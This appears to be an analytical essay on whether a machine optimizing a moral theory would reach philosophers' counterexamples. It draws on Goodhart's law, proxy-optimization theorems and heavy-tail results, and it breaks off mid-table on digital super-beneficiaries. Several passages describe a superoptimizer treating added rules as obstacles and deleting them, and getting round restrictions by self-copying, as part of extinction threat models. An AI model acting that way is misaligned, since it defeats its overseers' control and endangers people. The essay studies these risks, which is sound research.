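# Would an optimizer ever reach the far-fetched cases philosophers use against moral theories?

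## What a philosophical counterexample proves, and what an optimizer would do with it

Moral philosophers test theories of right and wrong against particular cases. A counterexample is a case, often imaginary, in which a theory gives a verdict that most people judge wrong. Many famous ones are strange, such as a creature that enjoys more than any human could, a world crowded with drab lives, or a machine that supplies perfect experiences. Philosophers use these cases to argue that a theory is false. Some writers on artificial intelligence use them to predict that a powerful machine given one of these theories as its goal would bring about the imagined state.

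Whether an optimizer would ever reach these far-fetched cases depends on how it chooses. An optimizer is any agent or process that selects states or actions because they score highly on an objective. The objective is explicit if somebody wrote it down in advance as a rule or formula. Total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, is about as close to a formula as moral theories get. It has a well-known counterexample. Suppose one world has one million people with excellent lives, and another has 120 million people whose lives are barely worth living. If an excellent life counts for 10 units of welfare and a drab one for 0.1, the sums are 10 million and 12 million, so the crowded world is better by this standard. Most people think it is worse. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose own version has ten billion people in the happier world,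 named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Total utilitarianism ranks the crowded world above the happy one, so a machine that maximized total welfare would produce the crowded world.

### From counterexample to forecast

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm describe the history of ethics as a merry-go-round, in which each theory meets a counterexample and each more sophisticated theory meets another. Hedonistic utilitarianism seems to tell people to plug themselves into pleasure machines. A strict duty to keep promises seems to forbid someone on the way to a lunch appointment from stopping to save the victim of a car crash. Muehlhauser and Helm take this pattern as a sign that no moral theory devised so far would produce a universe that people want if somebody enforced it everywhere.

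To illustrate this, they imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years, collect a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them everywhere until the end of time. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told. Two properties make it dangerous. Its "superpower" lets it reshape the world by efficient methods that no human would expect. Its "literalness" makes it follow its instructions exactly as specified, without using common sense to fill the gaps.

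They then replace the genie with a "machine superoptimizer", their term for an AI that is extremely good at reaching its goals, whatever those are, and test moral theories on it. A machine whose goal was pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each running one blissful moment in a loop. One whose goal was to satisfy human desires could probably score best by rewiring people to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. They think rules added from outside would not hold the machine back for long, since it would treat the rules as obstacles and could delete the code that contains them. A Santa Clara University page on superintelligent machines repeats this warning and cites them as its source.

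Muehlhauser and Helm describe the cases as intuition pumps and admit they cannot show that every moral theory would go wrong. They list thirteen theories they did not examine, including rule utilitarianism, prioritarianism and Kantian deontology, for readers to test in the same way.

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton raised a related worry in *Which consequentialism?* (2009). Consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, has many "free variables", such as what welfare consists in and how to combine the welfare of different people, and intuitions conflict about how to set them. The three also compared a machine built to implement one such theory with a human who professes the same explicit principles. The human's actions are shaped by other moral intuitions, mostly unspoken, which the machine would lack unless its designers remembered to write them down.

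Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, retells a case from the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart that compares a world of one million happy people with a world of two million, all equally happy. An average utilitarian is indifferent between them, and a total utilitarian prefers the larger. Two people who hold these views might agree about nearly every policy they ever face, but machines built on the two views would act differently as soon as creating people became easy, because population size would then be a free variable.

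Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) discusses this pattern, starting with a statistical example. Grip strength and arm strength are correlated, but the person with the strongest arm seldom has the strongest grip. Alexander thinks moral theories diverge in the same way, but more severely. They agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, because everybody formed their moral concepts on the same ordinary cases. He compares the theories to San Francisco Bay Area train lines that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then split towards opposite ends of the map, one to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. A passenger who has travelled only the shared stretch cannot tell which line he is on. Alexander writes that utilitarianism, taken to its limit, implies we should "tile the universe with rats on heroin", a result that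 a religious believer would find abominable rather than second best.

Alexander's claim is about which world each theory ranks best, whereas an ordinary counterexample is about how a theory ranks a pair of cases. The difference matters for machines because, if several theories have very different best worlds, at most one of those worlds can be the right one, and a machine that maximized any of the others would go badly wrong. But Alexander supports his claim only with a metaphor and some striking illustrations. He does not work out the best attainable world under any theory, and he sets the divergence in a future in which people have become more or less omnipotent.

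### A wrong ranking and a wrong choice

Brun separates the core of a thought experiment (a scenario, a question and an answer) from the argument built on the answer, and he observes that one core can serve in several arguments. People mostly use scientific thought experiments to work out what would happen, and ethical ones to work out how we should evaluate it. The Repugnant Conclusion is an evaluation, and the forecast lacks the extra premises needed to get from that evaluation to a claim about what a machine would do.

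Those premises concern the top of the ranking. A counterexample reveals a misranking, that is, a pair of states that the objective puts in the wrong order. An optimizer acts on the maximum, the state that the objective scores highest among all the feasible ones, and a state is feasible if it is physically possible and within the optimizer's power and resources. Add Smart's larger world to the two worlds of the Repugnant Conclusion:

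| State | People | Welfare of each | Total, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 120 million | 0.1 | 12 |
| M | 2 million | 10 | 20 |

The objective ranks A and Z incorrectly. But if all three states are feasible, the optimizer picks M, which has twice as many excellent lives as A, so the incorrect ranking doesn't affect the outcome. Critics may well be right that Z proves total utilitarianism false, but it would be a mistake to predict that the optimizer would pick Z.

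M might not be available. Perhaps there are only enough resources for one million excellent lives (A) or 120 million drab ones (Z), and for nothing better. The objective still wrongly ranks Z above A. That mistake was harmless when M was available, but it is now disastrous because Z is the highest-ranked option and the optimizer picks it.

Let F be the set of feasible states, U the objective, and V the true value of a state. The optimizer picks x*, the state in F with the highest U. It does worse than it could have only if F contains some state y with V(y) greater than V(x*). Ties aside, U ranks y below x*, so the pair is misranked and x* is the overrated member. Misrankings that do not involve x* do not affect its choice. Of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 feasible states, only 999 include x*.

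That count is less reassuring because the feasible set changes. A machine that acts over many years will face many sets of options, and a state that ranks below another option today may be the best one available tomorrow. Each change of circumstances makes a different group of pairs relevant.

The three-state example also counts against the common remedy of patching a theory against its known counterexamples. Suppose a designer worried about the Repugnant Conclusion adjusts the objective so that Z scores 9. A and Z are now in the right order, but the optimizer still picks M. If M were a terrible state that no philosopher had thought of, the patch would not prevent it. Such a patch protects people from the optimizer only if a known counterexample was the maximum before the change.

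However, philosophers do not choose their cases at random, which is the best argument for the forecast. *The train to crazy town*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen that effectively gives a method for constructing such cases. It starts with two options, one of which is plainly better in every respect except perhaps utility, and keeps adding tiny amounts of utility to the worse option while holding everything else fixed. If a theory can compare any two options and gives utility any weight, then either the added utility eventually outweighs everything else, or each further unit counts for less and less until it counts for almost nothing. This method produces the Repugnant Conclusion, as well as several other cases in which the tiny amounts are amounts of probability. A state built by piling up what the theory counts as good will tend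 to score very high, so it is much more likely to be the maximum than a state chosen at random.

The recipe sets no limit on resources. Its user adds utility without counting the resources it would take, and never asks whether the same resources, arranged differently, would have produced more utility, which an optimizer has to check.

Some of Muehlhauser and Helm's cases look stronger than others once we distinguish showing that a theory misranks an option from showing which option it ranks highest. Their discussion of desire satisfaction does address the highest-ranked option. They point out that human preferences are inconsistent, so no arrangement of the world could satisfy all of them, and that different people's desires conflict. Rewiring everyone to want the same easy thing would remove both obstacles, which is a good reason to expect it to score higher than any utopia built around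 people as they are. The broken lunch appointment, by contrast, shows that an absolute duty to keep promises gives the wrong verdict on one act, but it gives us very little evidence about what a machine with the goal of keeping promises would do. Such a machine might well spend its time collecting billions of trivial promises.

Three questions therefore decide whether a counterexample is also a forecast:

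1. Is the state feasible, given physical law and the resources that the optimizer commands?
2. Is it the maximum, or close to it, so that nothing else within reach scores much higher?
3. Would the search find it? Search is the procedure by which an optimizer generates and compares options, and a procedure that never generates an option cannot choose it.

Superpower, in Muehlhauser and Helm's sense, affects which states are feasible for the machine. Literalness affects which state counts as the maximum, because it guarantees that the machine will rank states by the formula as written. Muehlhauser and Helm assume that the search succeeds, since they define a superoptimizer by its success at reaching its goals.

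Real searches examine only some of the options. If a machine draws 1,000 options at random from a million, it has a one in a thousand chance of drawing the single best one, but a better than 99.99 per cent chance of drawing at least one from the best one per cent. A random search can therefore easily miss a very particular state, such as the one a philosopher happened to describe, but it is unlikely to miss every high-scoring state. This is why the second question should include closeness to the maximum.

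### Outlandish cases and doubtful intuitions

Philosophers argued about far-fetched cases long before anybody worried about machines, and their dispute also concerns what is possible. *Experiment THIS!*, an essay on thought experiments and libertarianism, quotes a passage of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in which Parfit called an imaginary case "deeply impossible" if it contravenes the laws of nature and set it apart from cases that are merely technically impossible. His later example, in *A Response* (1987), was a device that scans a traveller's cells and builds an exact replica of him on Mars out of new matter. Parfit expected that nobody would ever manage to copy a brain exactly, but he counted this as a merely technical impossibility, unlike a piece of floating iron.

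A machine with superpower might overcome technical obstacles, and it could then bring about many counterexamples that no human ruler could. But no amount of intelligence would let it bring about a deeply impossible case.

Jakob Elster (2011) discussed two arguments that impossible cases should not count against a moral theory. One is that moral principles exist to guide action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant to them. The other is that people lack the mental capacity to apply their intuitions to situations so far from anything they know. Roughly following Elster's labels, Walsh (2020), in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Admissibility of Outlandish Thought Experiments*, calls those who admit only cases that could plausibly occur "realists" and those who admit any conceivable case "conceivabilists".

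Conceivabilists reply to the argument from relevance that total utilitarianism is a claim about which outcomes are better than others, whether or not those outcomes will occur, so a single case in which it is wrong makes it false, however remote the case. Parfit held roughly this view. While discussing whether the utility monster, Robert Nozick's creature with a boundless capacity for enjoyment, is deeply impossible, he remarked that "even an impossibility may provide a test for our moral principles". Brun adds that a counterexample is decisive if the theorist aimed to preserve every clear judgement that people already make, but not if the aim was to improve on those judgements, since the theorist may then keep the theory and revise the judgement.

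Walsh noticed that Parfit does not allow impossible cases in every argument. One of Parfit's best-known arguments concerns a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child and gives him a bad start in life. Had she waited, she would have had a different child, so this one cannot complain that she harmed him by not waiting. Walsh asks us to imagine that humans could pause a pregnancy, as kangaroos can. Then she could have had the same child four years later, and he would have a complaint. Parfit's argument works only if we set the kangaroo case aside as impossible for creatures like us. Walsh calls this restriction, which is set by the laws of nature and present circumstances, the nomic constraint. He concludes that whether an outlandish case is allowed depends on the argument in which it appears.

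That conclusion fits machines well. Someone trying to refute total utilitarianism may use any case that makes sense, but someone predicting what a total-utilitarian machine would do must observe the nomic constraint, because the machine cannot leave the actual world. In *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, Dowding (2022) distinguishes five uses of imaginary cases: to illustrate a claim, to serve as an analogy, to bring out a contrast between similar cases, to test a general theory, and to represent the structure of a problem. Forecasting is not among them. He thinks poor arguments often arise when people lift a standard case out of its original context, and a case designed to test a theory is not guaranteed to work as a prediction.

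Elster's other argument, about the limits of intuition, suggests that people might be mistaken in thinking a state bad even if it passes all three tests, so that a competent optimizer really would bring it about. Stoner and Swartwood (2017), in *Fanciful Examples*, deny that strangeness itself makes judgements unreliable. They ask whether most of the audience can form a definite belief about the case and whether people stand by that belief after some reflection. If a snouted alien with seven feet landed and politely asked the way to the library, it would clearly be wrong to kill and eat it to see how it tastes, even though the case is absurd. Parfit's story of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday is harder to judge. Most readers think the man irrational at once, but find on reflection that they cannot really imagine being him.

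By that standard, some of the states that matter most for AI are doubtful cases. Hardly anyone can picture being a mind that runs one moment of bliss for ever, or grasp the difference between a billion lives and a billion billion. To show that human values are complicated, Muehlhauser and Helm cite experiments in which moral judgements shifted with the smell of fresh bread or with whether people felt clean. If those findings hold, they also count against the intuitions in Muehlhauser and Helm's own intuition pumps. Disagreement is another reason to doubt such intuitions. Dowding reports that in Joshua Greene's experiments one person in five disapproved of turning a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, although many philosophers take it as settled that turning it is acceptable. Some utilitarians also accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

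Strong and stable reactions still matter. If nearly everybody, after careful thought, would be horrified to see a machine produce some state, it would be reckless to build the machine on the chance that they are all confused. But because these reactions could be mistaken, the claim that an optimizer would choose a state and the claim that it would be wrong to do so need separate arguments.

### Three answers

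Muehlhauser and Helm come closest to saying plainly that an optimizer would reach the far-fetched cases. They think the machine's superpower would let it bring these cases about, and its literalness would make it do so. In a few cases they expect the same outcome that philosophers describe. For example, they think a machine told to minimize human suffering would find a painless way to kill everyone.

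The opposite answer is that an optimizer would seldom reach these cases. Different writers, who do not form a school, each support part of this answer. Parfit questions whether a utility monster is feasible. Some alignment researchers, who study how to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, doubt that trained agents search for extremes at all. Others think the danger depends on the theory. Reducing Suffering's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* argues that other ethical systems are much more likely to have intuitively bad consequences than preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy preferences. That is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser and Helm's argument about rewired desires, unless the formula protects the preferences people have before the machine changes them.

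Alexander's essay suggests an answer between these two. An optimizer would probably miss the particular states philosophers have described but reach some other state just as far from ordinary life. Muehlhauser and Helm say something similar in their more cautious passages, where they admit they cannot predict exactly what a pleasure-maximizing machine would do but still expect the result to be unwelcome. Alignment researchers call one version of this worry extremal Goodhart, in which a measure that tracked value well enough over the ordinary range stops tracking it once optimization pushes the world outside that range.

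## When optimization ends in an extreme state

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers start to use them as levers. Goodhart's law now refers more generally to what goes wrong when people optimize a proxy, a simpler measure that stands in for what they value. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure, two of which can arise from selection alone, without anybody tampering with the measure. In extremal Goodhart, the link between score and value breaks outside the familiar range. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score also selects for error in the score, so the winner tends to be somewhat worse than its score suggests.

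Every imperfect measure is subject to regressional Goodhart. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of it, where the score is the true value plus normally distributed noise, high scorers are still better than average. That is not guaranteed under extremal Goodhart, which they say can happen in two ways. People may have simplified the relationship between score and true value, as when they fit a straight line to data from a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship may itself change at some point. For example, an instrument for measuring wind speed may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, which makes its readings in those winds a poor guide to damage.

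A moral theory used as an objective could fail in either way. It may fit only the ordinary cases on which theories agree, as Alexander suggests, or the world may change so that the theory no longer fits, as when a machine rewires the desires it is supposed to satisfy. But the definition implies only that extreme worlds may differ from ordinary ones, not which world would maximize the objective or how good that world would be.

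### Features the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives an AI system an incomplete objective in a world of limited resources. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) restates the model to cover other proxies, such as a university department that counts its publications because it cannot measure their significance.

In this model, a state of the world is a list of n numbers, one for each feature that affects how good the world is, such as happiness or beauty. Each feature has a lower bound. Every state has a cost, which goes up whenever one feature goes up and the rest stay the same, and only states within a fixed cost limit are feasible. True value depends on all n features, while the proxy depends on only some of them and increases with each of those.

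Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an optimizer converges on a feasible state that maximizes the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose the proxy includes happiness but not beauty, and beauty in the final state is still above its lower bound. The optimizer could remove a little beauty without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to add a little happiness. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been the maximum.

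The argument holds however the optimizer moves from state to state, and it doesn't require the optimizer to disvalue beauty. Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making the same point informally: a system that optimizes only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Russell says only that this happens "often", whereas the theorem covers every missing feature, because the model assumes that each feature always uses up resources. That isn't always true. A dairy farmer who cares only about milk still feeds the cows, because hungry cows give less milk. Where a missing feature helps to produce one that the proxy includes, cutting it saves no resources, and the proof fails at its first step.

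The theorem also covers only proxies that leave features out. Neth distinguishes these from proxies that include the right features but give them the wrong weights, and philosophers' counterexamples include both kinds. A theory on which only pleasure matters leaves out whether the pleasant experiences are of anything real, so the theorem applies to it directly. The theorem doesn't apply when people reject the Repugnant Conclusion, because total utilitarianism includes both the number of lives and their quality, and they object to the rate at which it trades one for the other.

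### An example with two features

Neth illustrates the model with happiness (x) and beauty (y), each with a lower bound of zero. True value is x + y and the proxy is x. The limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature takes twice the resources of the one before. The best feasible state splits the resources evenly, at about (3.32, 3.32), and has a true value of 6.64. The optimizer instead reaches about (4.25, 0), which has a true value of 4.25.

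This is a loss of 1.75 if the world started at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and a gain of 0.25 if it started at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

Neth gives no figures for the states in between, but they are easy to work out. Suppose an optimizer starting at (3, 3) spends whatever is left in the budget and then begins to take resources from beauty:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
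| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Value rises at first, because the starting state uses only 16 of the available 20, and then falls. Neth notes that researchers have also seen this pattern in experiments with trained reward models. The last step trades one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness. An optimizer that stopped at 94 per cent of the highest possible score would leave the world exactly as good as it was at the start, so in this example nearly all the harm comes from the last few per cent of the score.

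A reader's comment on *All I know is Goodhart*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong, describes a similar case with straight lines instead of curves. True value is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x and y together cannot exceed 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, an optimizer raises the true value from 22 to 30 by putting idle resources into x, then lowers it to 20 by converting all the y into x. The commenter points out that somebody could know that the proxy is missing exactly one feature, and know the form of both the value function and the limit, but still not know when to stop, because that depends on how much is idle and on whether the missing feature is worth more than the one in the proxy.

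The optimizer's power also matters, though more power is not always worse. Neth keeps the limit at 20. If we raise it to 100 and repeat the calculation, the optimizer ends at (6.63, 0), a more extreme state than before but worth more than the 6 units at (3, 3). People who started at (3, 3) would be better off, but they would be further from the best feasible state, which would now be worth 11.29. The shortfall would grow from 2.40 to 4.66.

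Power helps here only because happiness can make up for lost beauty. If true value were happiness multiplied by beauty, every state without beauty would be worth nothing, however large the budget. Some missing features probably can't be made up for. For example, if an objective left out whether anybody was alive to enjoy the results, no quantity of results would compensate.

### When the end is worse than the start

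Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied when optimizing a proxy ends in disaster, and proposed a condition called Compactness. It requires that, for any level of value, however low, the states that are within resource limits and worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lower bounds on features. Roughly, this means that if an optimizer keeps lowering one feature without limit and uses the freed resources to raise the others, value eventually falls below the chosen level.

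Neth's example meets this condition. However far beauty falls, the budget never allows more than 4.32 units of happiness. If the lower bound on beauty were −10 instead of zero, the optimizer would end in a state worth about −5.68, and with a bound of −100 it would end near −95.68. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and any level of value, the proxy omits some feature whose lower bound, if low enough, lets value fall to that level. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, summarized the result by saying that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad.

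Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it does not specify where the lower bounds are. The example satisfies Compactness, yet an optimizer that starts at (2, 2) improves the world because beauty cannot fall below zero.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes any value function with a lower bound. Suppose we pass x + y through an S-shaped curve so that every state is worth something between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, and the optimizer still moves from the best state to the corner. But Compactness fails, because every feasible state is worth at least 0 and the set of feasible states is unbounded. The condition therefore depends on whether states can get infinitely bad, which isn't what went wrong. Neth adds that there are separate reasons to avoid unbounded value, which causes problems in choices under uncertainty.

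He suggests two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one missing feature above its lower bound. The proxy's maximum has all the missing features at their lower bounds, so it cannot be the best state. *Actual Balance* is stricter. It holds if some missing feature is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than today's world. Optimizing the proxy must then lead to a state worse than today's.

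Neither condition requires us to measure value precisely. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than which others. People who doubt that goodness can be measured in units can therefore still use both conditions.

A pessimistic forecast requires Actual Balance, which is a demanding condition. In Neth's example, it holds for a world that starts at (3, 3) with a limit of 20, but fails for one that starts at (2, 2). It also fails at (3, 3) if the limit is 100, because (6.63, 0) is then feasible and better. In general, a more powerful optimizer has more feasible states, and the condition fails if even one of them lacks the feature the theory omits but is still better than the current state. Anyone who predicts that a machine with a given moral theory would leave us worse off should therefore be able to name a feature that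 the theory omits, that the world now has, and whose complete loss could not be outweighed by anything the machine could achieve. Human survival is a plausible candidate, and beauty is a weaker one.

### Light and heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, take a statistical approach. They treat an option's score as its true value plus an error, without using features or budgets. Optimizing means discarding every option that scores below some threshold, and optimizing harder means raising the threshold. They ask what happens to the average true value of the remaining options as the threshold rises.

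They find that whether optimization ends in an extreme state depends on the tails, the parts of a distribution far from its centre. Height has light tails, as a normal distribution does, so no one is twice the average height. Wealth has a heavy tail, as a power law does, so a few people have a thousand times the average fortune.

Suppose true value always lies between 0 and 1 and some option scores 10 or more. A worthless option needs an error of at least 10 to score that high, while a perfect one needs an error of at least 9. With a standard normal error, an error of at least 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one of at least 10, so the high score is overwhelming evidence that the option is good. With a power law like the one El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, it is only 1.3 times as likely. For a score of 100 the same ratio falls to 1.03, so an enormous score is evidence of an enormous error but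 almost no evidence that the option is good.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when value and error are both normal, harder selection keeps raising true value, although score and value become less and less correlated among the top scorers. When value is bounded and the error follows a power law, they find that harder selection raises true value at first, but true value then drops back to the average of all the options.

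If the error is independent of value, selecting by score is never worse, on average, than a random draw, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold as a worse one. How reassuring this is depends on the pool of options. A random draw from the policies a government might seriously consider would be unremarkable, but a random draw from all the ways of arranging the matter on Earth would be a world with nobody in it. How the search generates its options therefore matters as much here as how it scores them.

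Raising the threshold can make the selected options worse if large errors are more common among bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but has a heavier tail where value is lower. As the threshold rises, the average value of the options that pass it falls without limit. Checking only the average and variance of the errors would not reveal this problem.

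Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this kind of dependence further. If value and error are both normal and value varies more than error, value keeps rising even when the two are correlated. In a heavy-tailed case they work out, where large errors go with low value, value falls towards its minimum. Oddly, it falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter. In their construction, a very large error is then hardly possible unless value is close to zero, so a huge score is even stronger evidence that an option is bad.

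| True value | Error | Average true value as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law, independent | Rises, then returns to the average of all options |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail, independent | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Power law, larger where value is low | Falls towards its minimum |

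The two papers define *weak* and *strong* versions of Goodhart's law differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law *weak* when further optimization is useless and *strong* when it is harmful, so a rise in value followed by a return to the average counts as strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it *strong* only when value goes to its minimum, so a return to the average counts as *weak*. They call it *benign* when score and value are no longer correlated among the top scorers but value still goes as high as it can.

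To apply the table, we need to know which row describes the real world. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that systems which change their own surroundings tend to have heavy-tailed errors, because feedback can make small mistakes grow. They simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what he has already seen, and scored 100,000 versions of it with a measure that underestimated the drift. Scores on the measure and on the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, while another version would have scored 56,539. They do not regard this toy example as compelling evidence about real systems.

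*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because an objective meant to capture human preferences leaves many dimensions unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. The paper also concedes that the tail results hold only for particular families of distributions, and that nobody can find out the tail of the error in advance, since that would require a formula for true value.

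Those concessions weaken the argument more than Maier and colleagues acknowledge. Having many unconstrained dimensions doesn't make a tail heavy. The sum of many independent light-tailed errors still has a light tail, although a single heavy-tailed error among them would make the sum heavy-tailed. Not knowing the tail is a good reason for caution, but it gives us little reason to treat the bad case as likely. Finite resources also put a ceiling on both score and error, so a result about what happens as the threshold rises without limit may describe a range that no optimizer reaches.

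### Proxies with good extremes

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong argues that for many pairs of proxy and true value, true value does not eventually fall, however hard an optimizer pushes the proxy. People often confuse the claim that it must fall with the tautology that maximizing a proxy yields no more true value than maximizing true value itself.

Armstrong shows that such pairs are easy to construct. For any proxy U and any value V that suffers from Goodhart's law, we can define a new value, 2U − V. Whenever V falls as U rises, the new value rises more than twice as fast as U. In Neth's example, the new value is 2x − (x + y), or x − y. A person with this value function would love happiness, dislike beauty, and be very pleased with (4.25, 0).

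Some commenters on Armstrong's essay thought this was cheating, because he builds the new value out of the proxy, whereas people in real life choose a proxy because they have seen it go along with something they cannot measure. But he also gives a more natural example, in which someone who cares about total or average welfare uses the proxy "do the best for the worst off". Average welfare can never be lower than the welfare of the worst-off person, so if an optimizer raises the worst-off person's welfare without limit, the average must rise without limit too.

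Another commenter used this to distinguish links between proxy and value that are only observed correlations from links that have a logical or physical basis. There is no reason to expect an observed correlation, such as the one between gross domestic product and human flourishing, to hold far outside the range of past experience. A link with a logical or physical basis may survive very strong optimization. For example, an object's mass goes with its number of protons and neutrons in practically every setting, and an optimizer would have to make something like a black hole to break the connection.

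Armstrong concludes that when we expect a proxy to turn bad at the extreme, we are relying on something we know about human values. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he discusses people who want a factory to make nails but tell a machine to maximize straight pieces of metal. We expect very few nails because we know what else the machine could do with the metal.

Moral theories fall somewhere between these cases. Nearly everyone agrees that welfare is part of what makes a world good, and philosophers did not pick it because it happened to correlate with goodness in a sample. A world with an immense amount of welfare therefore has at least that in its favour. The remaining question, which is the one in Actual Balance, is whether anything lost in reaching that world matters more.

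### What the theorems leave open

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the state an optimizer eventually converges to. Neth points out that it doesn't show how fast the missing features fall, and that nobody can say more without assumptions about the optimizer's path. The period in which things improve could last centuries or a few hours.

We also can't use the theorem to predict which extreme state an optimizer will reach. The missing features end up at their lower bounds, which might be mild or horrifying, but the theorem leaves open how the optimizer will arrange everything else. A machine that maximizes pleasure could fill the world with blissful digital minds, drugged rats, or something no philosopher has described, and each outcome would fit the theorem equally well.

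The NeurIPS meta-review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper recorded a concern about how well its results apply to real settings. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) address a similar concern by setting out what a formal model must contain to test the usual argument that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this hypothesis is true. They compare the problem to predicting whether a rocket will hit the Moon. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still be useful, but it must include the Moon's motion to test the argument that the rocket will miss because the Moon moves.

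The argument they examine is that people will specify their values imperfectly, that a machine with a flawed goal will have reason to take its surroundings apart for resources, that humans cannot survive this if it goes far enough, and that a powerful machine will get round any restrictions. From this they derive several conditions:

- Concepts such as "human" and "happy" must not be basic elements of the model. If the machine has one button marked "help" and another marked "harm", the model has assumed away the difficulty of defining them.
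- The machine must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be at least one way round restrictions: other agents to act through, the ability to make copies of itself, restrictions that are themselves part of the environment and so open to attack, or possibilities that the designer did not foresee.

Its makers must also have tried to represent reality with reasonable accuracy. For a rigorous proof, it must be simple enough for experts to work out near-optimal strategies.

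The models in this section cannot show whether a machine maximizing total welfare would leave any humans alive. In Neth's example, happiness is just a coordinate, nobody can take anything apart, and the modeller assumes that the cost limit holds. The statistical models have no environment. The models can still explain why an optimizer sacrifices what its objective leaves out, or why a very high score may be worthless as evidence.

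Kovarik and colleagues suspect that no model will meet all the conditions and remain simple enough to solve, since each condition makes the model more complicated. The real world meets all the other conditions but is too complicated to solve. Experiments might have to involve building the very systems whose safety is in doubt, so they think current scientific methods might not be able to detect the danger, if it exists. But they allow that the problem might divide into separate questions that can be answered with simpler models. They also stress that their hypothesis concerns only the limit of extreme optimization, which may be unattainable in practice.

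## Nozick's utility monster and digital minds

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", creatures that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Anyone who wants the greatest sum of welfare must therefore keep handing things over until the monster has everything, and Nozick thought this should embarrass utilitarians. He aimed the case at total utilitarianism, but it applies equally to the view that we should maximize average welfare, because in a population of fixed size the average rises and falls with the total.

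Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* that no such creature could exist. The world has billions of people, and a small fraction of the monster's resources would relieve their misery. The monster would be a better use of those resources only if its life were millions of times as good as any life we know. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) quotes a passage in which Parfit compares this gap to the gap between our best lives and the life of a barely conscious oyster, and says we cannot imagine the monster's life "even in the dimmest way". But he saw no such difficulty in imagining a very large population, which could use up just as many resources without any remarkable members.

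Parfit's reply is about how good the monster's life is, but a maximizer allocates resources by how much welfare the next unit would add. Barta defines the original monster in those terms, as a person whose marginal utility is greater than everyone else's in every situation. Suppose each loaf of bread adds 2 units to the monster's welfare, however many it has eaten, and never adds more than 1 to anyone else's. A maximizer would give the monster all the bread, even if its welfare started at minus a million and is still the lowest of anyone's. The monster therefore doesn't need a wonderful life, but it does need to keep gaining at a constant rate, which Barta doubts a finite mind could do forever.

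### Routes to a super-beneficiary

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that computers could get round both difficulties. By digital minds they mean machines with conscious experiences, desires and the ability to reason and make their own decisions. They prefer the term super-beneficiary to "utility monster", which they consider pejorative, and define it as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. Six of their nine routes to such a being matter most here. Each combines a claim about engineering with a claim about consciousness or welfare:

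| Route | What engineers would have to achieve | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fast copying | Enough hardware to run many copies | Each copy is conscious and counts separately |
| Low cost of living | Minds that need less energy than a human | Minds that cheap still have experiences |
| Subjective speed | Minds that run thousands of times faster | Welfare depends on experienced time, not clock time |
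| Hedonic skew | Minds without boredom or tolerance | Endlessly repeated pleasure keeps its value |
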